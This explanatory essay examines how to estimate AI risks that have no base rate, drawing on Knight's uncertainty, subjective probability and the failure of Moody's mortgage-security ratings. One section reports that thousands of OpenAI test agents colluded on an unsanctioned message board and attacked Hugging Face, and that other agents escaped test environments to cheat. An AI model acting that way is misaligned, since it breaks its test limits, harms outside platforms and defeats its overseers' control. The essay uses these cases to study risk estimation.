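# Estimating the risk of unprecedented AI capabilities when no base rates exist

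## What does it mean for a risk to have no base rate?

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Insurers, banks, engineers and drug regulators usually start from a base rate, which is how often the harm occurred in past cases, such as the share of borrowers who defaulted or patients who developed liver injuries. Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, must also judge harms that have never happened. There is no record from which to calculate a base rate for these harms, but the companies still have to decide whether to release their systems.

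*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards. That definition combines the probability that a harm occurs with its severity. When both are numbers, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a 1% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $500. An older definition, which the engineers Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981, starts with a scenario. Someone must first describe what could happen, then estimate how likely it is and how severe the consequences would be.

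### Base rates and reference classes

Suppose a car insurer covered 100,000 drivers last year, and 5,000 of them made a claim, for $4,000 on average. The base rate is 5% and the expected cost is $200 a driver. If conditions stay much the same, this year's claims will total about $20 million, even though the insurer can't tell which drivers will crash.

Now a new customer applies, a 19-year-old who lives in a village. Suppose that 12% of the insurer's drivers under 21 made a claim, and 3% of its rural drivers. All three percentages are correct, but the highest is four times the lowest. Which one applies depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the insurer treats as comparable. The insurer could narrow the class to 19-year-old villagers with the same make of car, but it may have had only six of those. Even if none of the six claimed, that would not show that a seventh cannot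 crash. Narrowing the class makes the past cases more like the new customer but leaves fewer of them, so choosing a class takes judgment, even in a business with excellent data.

A badly chosen reference class can reverse the conclusion. The economist Frank Knight repeated a textbook example in which American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. The general population mixes ages, sexes and occupations with very different death rates, and soldiers are not a fair sample of it, so the comparison does not show that the Philippines was healthier.

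### Knight's distinction

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. He argued that hazards with a steady frequency could not be the reason, because businesses can treat the losses as a fixed cost. A champagne producer who loses a constant share of bottles to bursting, for example, passes that cost on to the customer. Fire insurance also turns losses into a fixed cost for building owners by pooling the risk across many buildings. Knight therefore argued that profit had to come from something that could not be pooled.

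Knight sorted probability judgments by how well one can group the cases behind them. Throws of a perfect die are alike in every respect that matters, so anyone can calculate the chance of a six without throwing it. Nobody can calculate a building's chance of fire from first principles, but an insurer can count past fires among roughly similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has too few similar decisions to tabulate. Knight called the manufacturer's judgment an "estimate" and insisted that it differs from the other two, even though people also express it as a fraction. He reserved "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes in a group is known, and "uncertainty" for cases where no such group can be formed.

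Knight did not think the line was sharp. Nothing is wholly unique, so he thought one could always form a class "if the bars are let down" and one accepts a loose enough likeness. A manufacturer planning to extend a factory could count how many past extensions succeeded, but Knight found it hard to imagine one acting on the answer. Forecasters face the same temptation to use loose classes with frontier AI. An optimist can class a new system as consumer software, where catastrophes are close to unknown, while a pessimist can class it as a new weapon. Each gets a base rate, but the number depends mostly on the choice of class.

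Knight also saw that the manufacturer will judge how far to trust the estimate, and that this confidence matters as much to the decision as the estimate itself. But he called it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to treat that confidence as an objective probability of being right.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

A manufacturer can list what might go wrong, such as falling demand or rising costs, but have no agreed basis for giving those outcomes probabilities. Economists now commonly call this situation "Knightian uncertainty." Knight's own test was whether one can form a group of similar cases, and he mentioned only in passing occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. Such occurrences matter a good deal for AI, so it helps to distinguish three situations: known odds, as in car insurance; listed outcomes without odds; and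 unlisted events, which no analyst has thought of.

Kay and King (2020) make only one distinction in *Radical Uncertainty*. Uncertainty is "resolvable" if one can look the answer up or describe it with a known probability distribution, and all other uncertainty is "radical". Radical uncertainty therefore covers both outcomes that people can list but not assign odds to and outcomes that nobody has listed. Kay and King place most of real life between what can be measured and what can't be imagined. A pandemic belongs there. In an article also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, Kay points out that the two had written before Covid-19 that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. Many people had listed that outcome, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask, before or after the fact, for the probability that a pandemic would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

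In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are mainly concerned with unlisted events. They say that anyone assessing frontier AI faces "deep ambiguity", because many of the possible harms are unanticipated as well as unobserved. They contrast this with drug safety. A regulator may not know how often a new drug will injure the liver, but doctors know what liver injury looks like, how to test for it and how it harms the patient. Only the frequency is unknown, and trials can measure it. Medicine took more than a century to build the standard vocabularies, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make this possible. Carpenter and colleagues see nothing comparable for AI, where an analyst may not know what to look for. They also warn of what the essayist Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

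Probabilities over all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so leaving an outcome off the list gives it a probability of zero. If an analyst gives four disasters a 1% chance each and assigns the remaining 96% to "no disaster", they have ruled out any fifth disaster without deciding to. Adding "something else" to the list is more honest, but it is hard to estimate how severe that would be or to say what evidence should raise or lower its probability.

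### Probability as a degree of belief

A long tradition holds that a risk with no base rate still has a probability. For the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage, a probability is a person's degree of belief. Anyone who is uncertain has degrees of belief, so there is always a probability, even without a record of past cases. De Finetti provocatively wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in a 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces with notes. He meant that probability does not exist in the world as a property of dice or buildings. One of his examples is a run of digits from far along the decimal expansion of π. The digits are fixed, but a person who has not looked them up can reasonably give each possible digit one chance in ten.

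Ramsey used betting to argue for the view. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, and $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it stays dry. Together the tickets cost $120 and pay back $100, so the buyer loses $20 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and people can avoid it by holding beliefs that obey the rules of probability. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972), a revised edition of a 1954 book, reaches a similar conclusion from postulates about consistent choice. Savage called personal probability "a good key, and the best yet known" to the valid uses of probability, though the book also has a section on the view's shortcomings.

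Kay replies that sensible people decline most bets. He neither knows nor cares which horse will win a future Gold Cup, and no bookmaker will profit from his ignorance. That is a fair answer about horses. It is weaker for an AI developer, who must either release a system or hold it back and has something at stake both ways. Refusing to name a number does not get the developer out of the choice. (How to choose in that position is a separate problem, with its own rules.)

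The subjective view is right that a number is always available. Knight would not have disputed this, since the manufacturer in his example produces one. But the betting argument cannot show that the number is a good estimate. It only requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, and someone who gives a catastrophe a 50% chance and its absence 50% is exactly as safe from a Dutch book as someone who says 0.1% and 99.9%.

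Data would ordinarily settle the disagreement between those two people. A simple version of Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising a degree of belief, treats each opinion as if it came from imagined past cases. One analyst reasons as though from one failure in 10 cases and the other as though from one in 1,000, so they begin at 10% and 0.1%. If they are estimating car insurance claims, both can add a real record of 500 claims from 10,000 drivers. The first moves to 501 in 10,010, or 5.0%, and the second to 501 in 11,000, or 4.6%, which almost eliminates their hundredfold disagreement. For an unprecedented event they have no record to add, so the disagreement remains. If the event then happens on the first real occasion, the analysts move to 2 in 11 and 2 in 1,001, or about 18% and 0.2%. That observation roughly doubles both estimates but leaves them about ninety times apart.

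On the subjective view, the absence of data makes a probability impossible to check as well as unstable. If a forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the forecaster may have been wrong or unlucky. A thousand separate 1% forecasts can be checked, since about ten of the events should occur. Knight observed that the only way to learn what estimates in general are worth is to tabulate how they turned out. He added that one can group a person's decisions across many different situations and use that record to judge how far to trust their next one. How much that helps depends on whether skill at the old questions carries over to the new one.

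Running a simulation many times does not make up for a missing record of past events. Kay complains about analysts who invent a simulation's inputs, run it thousands of times and call the spread of results a probability distribution. This can show which inputs matter most, but the resulting probabilities are no more reliable than the guesses they are based on.

### What a developer of frontier AI has data on

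AI developers have a great deal of data, most of it about capability, meaning what an AI system can do. In an evaluation, a test under set conditions, testers can give a system the same hacking problem hundreds of times and count the successes. Propensity, how readily the system does something unprompted, is harder to measure because the count depends on the circumstances that the testers think to create. The resulting harm in the world also depends on who is attacking, who is defending and what obstacles the attacker faces. Sometimes there are data on harm but not on propensity. For example, insurers have records of what cyberattacks by people cost, but those records do not measure how often an AI system would start an attack on its own.

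Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at assessing capability, which they define as a source of risk. A score on a hacking test, for example, is one input to a risk estimate, but decision-makers need to know how likely harm is and how large it would be.

An incident in July 2026 shows that a developer can be measuring a capability while having no base rate for a related propensity. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. The evaluation organisation METR later sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in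 less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI was collecting capability data at the time, but it had no prior frequency for a large group of agents joining forces against the rules of their own test.

The risk of the July events may have had a base rate, depending on the reference class. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping their closed test environments to cheat. The July events therefore join dozens of others if the class is "AI agents break the rules of a test", but they are the only member if it is "more than a thousand agents break the rules together". An analyst using the broader class would have had some reason to expect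 trouble but very little idea of its scale.

The incident also does not supply a base rate for next time, because the July events are closer to one observation than to 1,200. Dividing 1,200 by the tens of thousands of agents in the test gives a few per cent, but that calculation treats the agents as separate cases in the way that drivers are. Later arrivals joined a board that earlier ones had set up, and METR found that the agents who first looked for a way to cheat had usually received, by mistake, a task with no solution. Statisticians speak of a common cause when one condition makes several supposedly separate failures happen together.

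According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically. A log would give the numerator of a base rate. The denominator also requires counting the comparable occasions on which nothing went wrong, and each new AI system casts some doubt on whether earlier occasions are still comparable.

### The AI system and the risk model

AI developers call their products models, while banks use the word for their methods of estimating losses. To avoid confusion in comparisons with finance, "AI system" will mean the thing being assessed, and "risk model" will mean the method, with all its assumptions, that turns evidence into an estimate of risk. Touzet and colleagues divide risk modelling into building scenarios, which trace the path from a source of risk to a harm, and estimating each scenario's likelihood and severity.

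An AI system and the risk model used to assess it can each be at fault without the other. A poor risk model can produce an alarming estimate for a harmless system or a comforting one for a dangerous system. For example, a risk model might multiply the rate at which a single agent misbehaves when alone by the number of agents. Even if the arithmetic is correct and the single-agent rate is well measured, the estimate assumes that the agents stay alone. It fails if they find each other, as they did in July 2026, and no test of a single agent would have examined that assumption. Bankers use the term "model risk" for the chance of harm from relying on a wrong or misused risk model. When rating agencies graded mortgage securities before 2007, the security corresponded to the AI system and the agency's rating method to the risk model.

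## How did rating agencies put numbers on mortgage securities that had no history?

A credit rating is a short letter grade that gives an agency's opinion of how likely a bond is to lose its holders money. Moody's, one of the three large American agencies, uses a scale that runs from Aaa at the top through Aa, A and Baa to the grades that investors call junk. (Other agencies write AAA and BBB for Aaa and Baa.) Moody's could draw on decades of defaults when it rated company bonds. It used the same scale for the securities that bankers built out of mortgages before 2007, although it had almost no defaults on those securities to count.

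### From mortgages to CDOs

A bank buys several thousand mortgages from lenders, pools them and sells mortgage-backed bonds, whose holders receive the borrowers' monthly payments. The bank divides the bonds into tranches, which differ in risk because they take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a $100 million pool has a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle tranche of $15 million and a senior tranche of $80 million. If the mortgages lose $8 million, the bottom investors lose all $5 million, the middle investors lose $3 million and the senior investors lose nothing. Senior investors accept a lower interest rate in return for that protection.

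The middle tranches were hard to sell, so bankers repackaged them into new securities, according to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report. They pooled middle tranches from many different mortgage-backed bonds and divided the pool into new tranches, creating a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. Agencies gave most of a typical CDO their top rating, although it consisted largely of tranches rated BBB or A. Some of the CDOs' lower-rated tranches then went into other CDOs, including at least half of those rated below AAA from one CDO, Kleros Real Estate Funding III.

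The case for the top rating was diversification. Bankers argued, and the agencies agreed, that if one BBB bond went bad, the next had only a small chance of going bad at the same time. The commission's staff illustrated this with two bonds in a preliminary report of April 2010, *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis*. In a simple version, each bond has an even chance of paying $1 or nothing, and a bank sells a senior claim on the first dollar to come in and a junior claim on the second. The senior claim fails only if both bonds fail. If the bonds are independent, the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is half the risk of a single bond. If they always fail together, the chance is 0.5, and the senior claim is no safer than a single bond.

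The junior slice's chance of failure moves the other way, falling from 0.75 to 0.5. The expected total payout from the two slices is $1 in either case. Default correlation, the degree to which one bond's failure makes another's more likely, therefore changes who bears the losses but not the expected total. Buyers of the senior slice are relying on that correlation being low.

### Moody's calculation

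Gary Witt, a statistician who rated CDOs at Moody's from 2000 to 2005, explained the agency's method to the commission in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010). The analysts started with the existing rating of each bond in the CDO's pool, not with the mortgages, and used a standard table to convert that rating into a default probability. For a pool of BBB bonds, the result was about 5%.

Next, they replaced the real pool with an imaginary one in which each bond failed or survived independently of the others. Bonds that tend to fail together give less protection than the same number of independent bonds, so the imaginary pool contained fewer bonds than the real one. Moody's called the number of bonds in the imaginary pool the diversity score. A pool of a hundred related bonds might have a diversity score of ten.

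Independence makes the rest easy. If D independent bonds each have a default probability p, the chance that exactly k of them fail is

C(D, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(D − k)

where C(D, k) is the number of ways to pick k bonds out of D. The same binomial formula gives the odds of k heads in D tosses of a biased coin, and Moody's called its method the binomial expansion technique.

In Witt's example, a hundred BBB bonds of $1 million each back a senior note of $70 million, so the senior investors lose money only if the pool loses more than $30 million. Moody's might model the pool as ten independent bonds of $10 million, each with a 5% chance of failing completely. The senior investors then lose money if more than three fail. The chance of no failures is 59.87%, of one 31.51%, of two 7.46% and of three 1.05%, which leaves about 0.1% for more than three. Witt added up rounded figures and got about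 1 in 900 (it is closer to 1 in 970), good enough for a rating of about Aa2. If Moody's models the same hundred bonds as twenty independent bonds of $5 million, more than six have to fail, and the chance drops to about 1 in 30,000, which Witt called "clearly Aaa".

Moody's based its ratings on expected loss, so the analysts also needed to know how much investors would lose. If four of the ten bonds fail, the pool loses $40 million and the senior investors lose $10 million of their $70 million, or 14.3%. Multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding up the results gives the senior investors an expected loss of about 0.016% with the ten-bond pool and 0.00026% with the twenty-bond pool. Finally, the analysts compared the result with a table of limits that Moody's had drawn up in 1989. The five-year limit for Aaa was 0.0016%, or $16 per $1 million. If Witt's 5% is a five-year figure,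 the expected loss with ten bonds is about ten times the Aaa limit, while the expected loss with twenty bonds is well below it.

To rate a real CDO, the analysts ran its payment rules under about a hundred combinations of interest rates, default timing and early repayment. They also raised the default probabilities by a stress factor when a tranche's target rating was high.

Nobody could have checked a limit of 0.0016% against experience. If every default wiped out the whole investment, the limit would allow one default in five years among 62,500 bonds. Moody's also did not always apply this limit. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, an account agreed with Moody's, the agency began in April 2004 to rate many Aaa CDO tranches against a looser target, the geometric mean of the limits for Aaa and for Aa1, the next grade down. If the Aa1 limit is ten times the Aaa limit,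 that target is about three times the Aaa limit. In its minutes, the committee called the change "certainly ad hoc" but defended it by arguing that the Aaa limit was far stricter than the default record of companies rated Aaa. Moody's never announced the change to the market at large.

### Where the data ran out

*Moody's Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs* (Gluck and Remeza, 2000) describes the agency's method for rating CDOs that mixed mortgage bonds with securities backed by credit cards, aircraft leases and other debts. Moody's acknowledged that it had no reliable evidence on how often such securities would default or how much investors would get back, because they had a short history and had rarely defaulted.

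Gluck and Remeza worked backwards from a bond's rating to its default probability. Each rating stood for an expected loss, so they divided that loss by the share of their money that investors would lose in a default. Suppose a bond's rating stood for an expected loss of 1%, and Moody's assumed that investors would recover 40% after a default. The default probability was then 1% divided by 60%, or about 1.7%. Moody's analysts had derived the recovery rates by running loss scenarios through typical deals and noting how badly each tranche did, rather than from actual recoveries.

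The default probability in a CDO rating was only as reliable as Moody's earlier rating of the underlying mortgage bond. According to the Department of Justice, from 2001 Moody's did not calculate an expected loss for mortgage tranches below Aaa, which were the tranches used to build CDOs. Instead, it used a simple arithmetic rule designed to reproduce the ratings that an older method would have given. In October 2007 a senior manager wrote that a first check had found the ratings "4 notches off" (a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from Baa1 to Baa2).

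The weakest input was the correlation between defaults. So few defaults were on record that nobody could count how often two bonds had failed together. Gluck and Remeza wrote that their assumptions rested on "a priori views" about which kinds of security were related. They also drew on long discussions with the Moody's analysts who specialised in each kind, and on "a considerable degree of common sense". Witt called the correlations "educated guesses".

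Witt reconstructed the table that Moody's was using in 2004 and 2005 for bonds of investment grade (Baa or better). Some of the entries were:

| Pair of bonds | Assumed default correlation |
|---|---|
| Two prime mortgage bonds | 14% |
| Two subprime mortgage bonds | 14% |
| One prime and one subprime mortgage bond | 3% |
| A mortgage bond and a credit card bond | 7.5% |
| A home mortgage bond and a commercial mortgage bond | 0% |
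| An aircraft lease bond and a mutual fund fee bond | 0% |

A correlation of 14% means that if one of two bonds with a 5% default probability fails, the other's chance of failing rises to about 18%. With a correlation of 3%, it rises only to about 8%. Some of the table's entries look odd even without hindsight. The table shows a higher correlation between prime mortgage bonds and credit card bonds than between prime and subprime mortgage bonds. Aircraft lease and mutual fund fee securities both took heavy losses after the September 11 attacks and the end of the technology boom, yet several years later the table still listed their correlation as zero. A single episode is weak evidence of a lasting link, though, and the losses had partly different causes. Gluck and Remeza said the zeros were not literal, since every sector depends on the wider economy, and they relied on the stress factors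 to account for that dependence.

The agencies also considered causes that could make many loans default together. They wanted no more than about 20% of the underlying loans to come from any one state, with higher ceilings for California, New York and Texas. They treated bonds that the same issuer sold in the same year as almost certain to behave alike. These precautions were sensible, but each was a judgment, and the agencies had no record of defaults they could use to check whether 20% was the right ceiling.

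To turn the correlations into a diversity score, Moody's chose the imaginary pool so that its losses had the same average and the same spread as those of the real one. For n equal bonds with default probability p and correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the share that defaults (a measure of its spread) is p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. For D independent bonds it is p(1 − p) / D. Setting the two equal gives

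D = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As the pool grows, D approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 14%, a pool of subprime bonds could therefore never score much above 7, however many bonds it held.

The manager could raise the score by mixing bonds with different labels. A hundred subprime bonds score 6.7 by this formula. If fifty of them are prime instead, the 3% entry applies to half of the pairs and the score rises to 10.7, although every bond still depends on American homeowners. The table below applies the formula to Witt's example, with a hundred bonds at 5% and a $30 million cushion.

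| Default correlation | Diversity score | Chance that the senior note loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 9% | 10 | 1 in 970 |
| 13% | 7 | 1 in 270 |
| 24% | 4 | 1 in 70 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 in 20 |

An analyst who had talked to specialists and applied common sense could have defended any figure in the first four rows, but the answers in those rows differ by a factor of more than 400. Gluck and Remeza gave prominent and honest warnings about the data, but only in the methodology paper. A CDO note that passed got the same Aaa rating as a company with a century of accounts, and an investor could not tell from the rating which of the two was based on guesses.

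### The normal copula

After the losses of 2001 and 2002, many people in the CDO business blamed the variety of assets in the pools, since no manager could be an expert on both aircraft leases and mutual funds. Looking for safer assets, managers moved into mortgage bonds, which seemed to have a good record. The pools became less varied, and the average diversity score of Moody's-rated CDOs built from middle tranches fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004.

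The binomial method works poorly at low scores. Suppose Moody's had modelled Witt's $100 million pool as four independent bonds of $25 million. Losses from two failures would exceed the cushion, and the chance of at least two is about 1 in 70. Splitting the pool into five bonds of $20 million should make it safer, but the chance rises to about 1 in 44, because two failures would still exceed the cushion and there are more pairs of bonds that could fail. When a hundred real bonds are modelled as only four or five, quirks like this can decide the rating. Witt thought the modelled pool was becoming too different from the real one.

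In June 2005 Moody's switched to a method that other agencies and the investment banks were already taking up, the normal copula. GlobalCapital's *Standard & Poor's CDO Evaluator* calls it the market's standard model for dependence between defaults and credits it to a paper by Li in 2000. A copula is a formula for joining separate probabilities into a joint one. The normal copula gives each bond a hidden score, a rough stand-in for financial health, which follows a bell curve. A bond with a 5% default probability fails if its score falls in the lowest 5% of the curve. The scores move together because each one mixes a number that all the bonds share with a number of its own:

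score = √ρ × (shared number) + √(1 − ρ) × (own number)

Here ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. A computer draws all the numbers at random, counts how many bonds fail, and repeats this many thousands of times. In most runs the shared number is close to average and few bonds fail, but occasionally it is very low and many fail at once. Moody's set ρ at 27% for two subprime bonds issued a year apart. At that correlation, a shared number two standard deviations below average raises every bond's chance of default from 5% to about 24%. A draw at least that low comes up about once in 44 runs.

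The new table still needed correlations, and Moody's still had few defaults from which to estimate them, so it used past upgrades and downgrades of its own ratings on such securities. According to Asset Securitization Report's *Moody's changes correlation assumptions*, the agency said its earlier approach had suffered from the lack of default data. Witt believed the new figures came from a more systematic study than the old ones, mainly because more data existed by 2005. But rating changes partly reflect Moody's opinions, so an analyst can use them to estimate joint defaults only if the ratings had been tracking the real risk.

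Witt warned against comparing the new correlations directly with the old ones, because the new ones are between hidden scores and the old ones are between defaults. For a pair of subprime bonds, the new correlation is 27% and the old one is 14%, but if each bond has a 5% default probability, a copula correlation of 27% is equivalent to a default correlation of only about 8%. Although this is below the old 14%, the copula gives more weight than the binomial method to outcomes in which a large part of the pool fails together. In Witt's hundred-bond example, the copula gives senior investors roughly a 1% chance of a loss, about ten times the figure for ten independent bonds.

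Moody's stress factors had already made up for much of that difference, so actual ratings moved less. Witt compared the two methods, with the stress included, on a pool with a diversity score of 10. For a tranche with a 21% cushion beneath it, the expected loss was 0.0113% under the new method and 0.0050% under the old. With a 19% cushion, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.0191% and 0.0200%. So the change probably made the top rating somewhat harder to get for CDOs made from middle tranches. Witt was less sure about CDOs made from better-rated bonds. The bell curve has thin tails, meaning it treats extreme outcomes as very rare, and safe-looking pools lose money only in extreme outcomes.

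Witt had proposed a version of the binomial formula with correlation built in in 2004. Moody's chose the copula instead, then used Witt's formula as a shortcut for it. *Moody's Modeling Approach to Rating Structured Finance Cash Flow CDO Transactions* (Xie and Witt, 2005) describes how analysts simulated the pool with the copula, then adjusted the simpler formula until its losses were skewed to the same degree. The mathematics was better than in 2000 and dealt with the odd results at low diversity scores, but Moody's still had no way to know what the correlation between two mortgage bonds would be in conditions that neither bond had been through.

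### Predicted and actual losses

By the commission's count, Moody's gave its Aaa rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. If each had carried the highest five-year expected loss allowed for an Aaa rating, their combined expected losses would have been less than the loss from one average security failing completely.

House prices began to fall nationally in 2006 and 2007, and borrowers across the country defaulted in large numbers. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006. A downgrade is only a change of opinion, and many of those bonds kept paying. Just under 10% of the Aaa mortgage bonds issued in 2006 became impaired, meaning that investors had lost money or very probably would. Among Aaa CDO notes issued that year, the share was over 80%.

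In *Collateral Damage*, Cordell and colleagues (2012) counted 727 CDOs of this kind, worth $641 billion, and estimated that about $420 billion of that would be lost. Their estimate covers every tranche, including the bottom ones that investors knew to be risky. But most of each CDO was rated Aaa, so if two-thirds of the total is lost, a good part of the loss has to fall on the Aaa notes.

The Aaa mortgage bonds and the Aaa CDO notes both depended on American home loans, and Moody's rated them without a long record of defaults. The mortgage bonds did far worse than their rating implied, but about nine in ten escaped impairment. To rate the CDOs, Moody's used its own ratings of the middle tranches as data and guessed how often those tranches would fail together. Each input had an error that made the Aaa notes look safer than they were, and the two errors compounded each other.

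Bad luck can't plausibly explain a gap this large. Still, the failed notes don't count as thousands of independent tests of Moody's method, because one housing slump caused most of the failures. METR's 1,200 agents were not 1,200 separate cases for much the same reason. The slump showed that the assumed correlations were much too low for a nationwide fall in house prices, but a single event is not enough to estimate the correct correlation.

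Witt later accepted that the correlations in both the old and new tables should have been higher. Witt also thought that anyone arguing for much higher figures in 2005 would have struggled to justify them, because the historical data did not support them and investors were accepting ever smaller premiums for holding Aaa CDO notes. People who have studied the failure disagree about how much of it was due to the correlations and how much to worsening loans, data from unusually good years, or the fees that issuers paid for their ratings.

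## Why did the mortgage ratings fail?

The main explanations are a lack of data, a design that magnified small errors, and fees that rewarded lenient ratings. The lesson for AI depends on which of these caused the failure. If the cause was a lack of data, an AI developer mainly needs more testing and wider margins for error. If it was the magnification of errors, the developer should distrust any estimate that reaches a tiny probability by multiplying several larger ones. If it was the fees, a better risk model will help little unless someone with no stake in the result checks it.

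### What the record left out

Lenders made about $97 billion of subprime mortgages in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) points out that large-scale subprime lending was too recent to have much of a default record, and that borrowers' credit quality fell as the market grew. Much of the evidence therefore came from loans that were safer than those Moody's was rating.

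The data also contained no large national fall in house prices. Prices had fallen nationally in the Great Depression, but Witt says people regarded the 1930s as a remote episode that would not come back. Moody's used fairly recent data, which amounted to assuming that no such fall would happen. So the shortage of data was partly due to the choice of reference class. That choice was defensible, since banking rules had changed a great deal since the 1930s, but it left analysts with no example of the event most likely to make all the securities fail together.

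Moody's tried to allow for this. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein* (2010), Stein, who ran quantitative research at Moody's, describes a new risk model for subprime mortgage bonds that his team began building in 2005. The team fitted the model to data on past loans, then tried it on mortgage pools that the company's mortgage specialists knew well. The specialists thought the predicted losses were too low, so the team changed the inputs until the predictions matched their views. For example, it assumed that fewer borrowers would repay early, because a loan that has been paid off can't default.

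To find the cushion needed for an Aaa rating, the team simulated 1,250 economic scenarios and multiplied the losses in the worst one by more than two. The specialists' expectations also determined the multiplier. An interviewer asked what the model was for if the analysts' beliefs determined the answer. Stein replied that it ranked pools consistently and let investors see what drove the ratings. He thought past data were a good guide to the shape of a relationship, such as how early repayment depends on the structure of a loan, but a poor guide to the level of losses.

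Expert judgment made the ratings stricter than the data alone would have, but they were still far too lenient. Stein also said that, in recent experiments at Moody's, even adding data from the crisis did not produce large enough extreme losses. If that is right, a somewhat longer record would not have fixed a purely statistical method. The specialists' judgment was also a weak check on the data, because they had presumably formed their views in the same good years.

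Stein argued that nobody can tell from a single outcome whether a probability was right, which is fair for a moderate probability but much less so for a tiny one. Suppose one analyst had given the housing slump a 1 in 10 chance and another 1 in 10,000. The slump should shift anyone's odds between the two by a factor of 1,000 in favor of the first analyst, though it doesn't prove that analyst right.

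### How small errors grew

Suppose a senior claim fails only if three independent bonds all default. If each bond has a 10% chance of defaulting, the claim has a 0.1% chance of failing. If the true chance of default is 20%, the claim has a 0.8% chance of failing, so an analyst who underestimates each bond's risk by a factor of two underestimates the senior claim's risk by a factor of eight. In Witt's example of ten independent bonds, the senior investors lose money if more than three default. Doubling each bond's default probability from 5% to 10% raises the investors' risk of loss from 0.10% to 1.3%, a more than twelvefold increase.

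The rating scale left little room for such errors. Coval and colleagues reproduce estimates by Fitch, the third large agency, in which a company bond rated AAA has a 0.19% chance of defaulting within ten years. A bond thirteen times as likely to default would have about a 2.5% chance, roughly Fitch's figure for A−, six grades lower.

Coval and colleagues then simulated pooling and slicing twice, as bankers did when they built CDOs out of mortgage bonds. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds, each with a 5% default probability over five years. Investors recovered half their money after a default, and the default correlation within a pool was 20%. The middle tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12%. Those 40 middle tranches formed a new pool, which they sliced at the same points. The table shows the resulting ratings, without plus and minus signs, as they changed one assumption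 at a time.

| Assumption changed | Senior tranche, first round | Middle tranche, first round | Middle tranche, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | AAA | BBB | AAA |
| Default probability 7.5% | AAA | B | BBB |
| Default probability 10% | A | CCC | Below the scale |
| Default correlation 40% | A | BB | B |
| Default correlation 60% | BBB | B | C |

Two of these tranches start with the same AAA rating, but one is far more sensitive to errors in the default probability. When that probability doubles to 10%, the first-round senior tranche loses 0.01% of its expected payoff, while the second-round middle tranche loses half. That fits what happened to the 2006 securities, where Aaa CDO notes did far worse than Aaa mortgage bonds.

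Small errors can't fully explain the failures, though. The most senior second-round tranche kept its AAA rating when the default probability doubled, and also when the correlation tripled. Coval and colleagues assumed throughout that defaults in one pool were independent of defaults in another, which greatly understates the risk for 40 pools of American mortgages. The safest CDO notes could fail only if the errors were large or the pools failed together.

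A common cause can make bonds fail together without changing the average default rate. Suppose Witt's ten bonds face a one-in-ten chance of a bad housing market, in which each bond fails with probability 32%, and that otherwise each fails with probability 2%. The average is still 5%, since 0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2% = 5%. But in the bad market, the chance that more than three bonds fail is about 40%, which adds 4.0 percentage points to the overall chance. The good market adds less than 0.003 percentage points. The total is about forty times the 0.10% for independent bonds.

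An analyst who studied the bonds one at a time could not tell these two situations apart, because each bond defaults 5% of the time in both. A short record would make the problem worse. If the bonds last five years, twenty years of history covers only four such periods, and there is about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) that none of them included a bad market. The analyst would then see bonds failing 2% of the time, with no sign that they fail together, and would put the chance of more than three failures at about 1 in 33,000 when it is actually 1 in 25.

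Using the right default correlation would not have fixed the estimate either. The correlation in the example is about 17%, not far above the 14% that Moody's assumed for two subprime bonds in 2004. With 17%, the diversity-score formula replaces the ten bonds with about four independent ones and puts the senior investors' risk at 1.4%, roughly a third of the true 4.0%. The formula matches the average and spread of losses, but two pools with the same average and spread can still differ in how often they have very large losses.

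Adding more bonds doesn't help either. With a hundred independent bonds, the chance that more than 30% fail is less than one in a trillion. If the same bad market could hit all hundred, the chance is about 6%, which is higher than with ten bonds. A larger pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers and leaves almost only the shared risk. Coval and colleagues compare owning a senior tranche to selling insurance against a slump in the whole economy. The owner collects steady payments for years, then takes losses when nearly everything else is failing.

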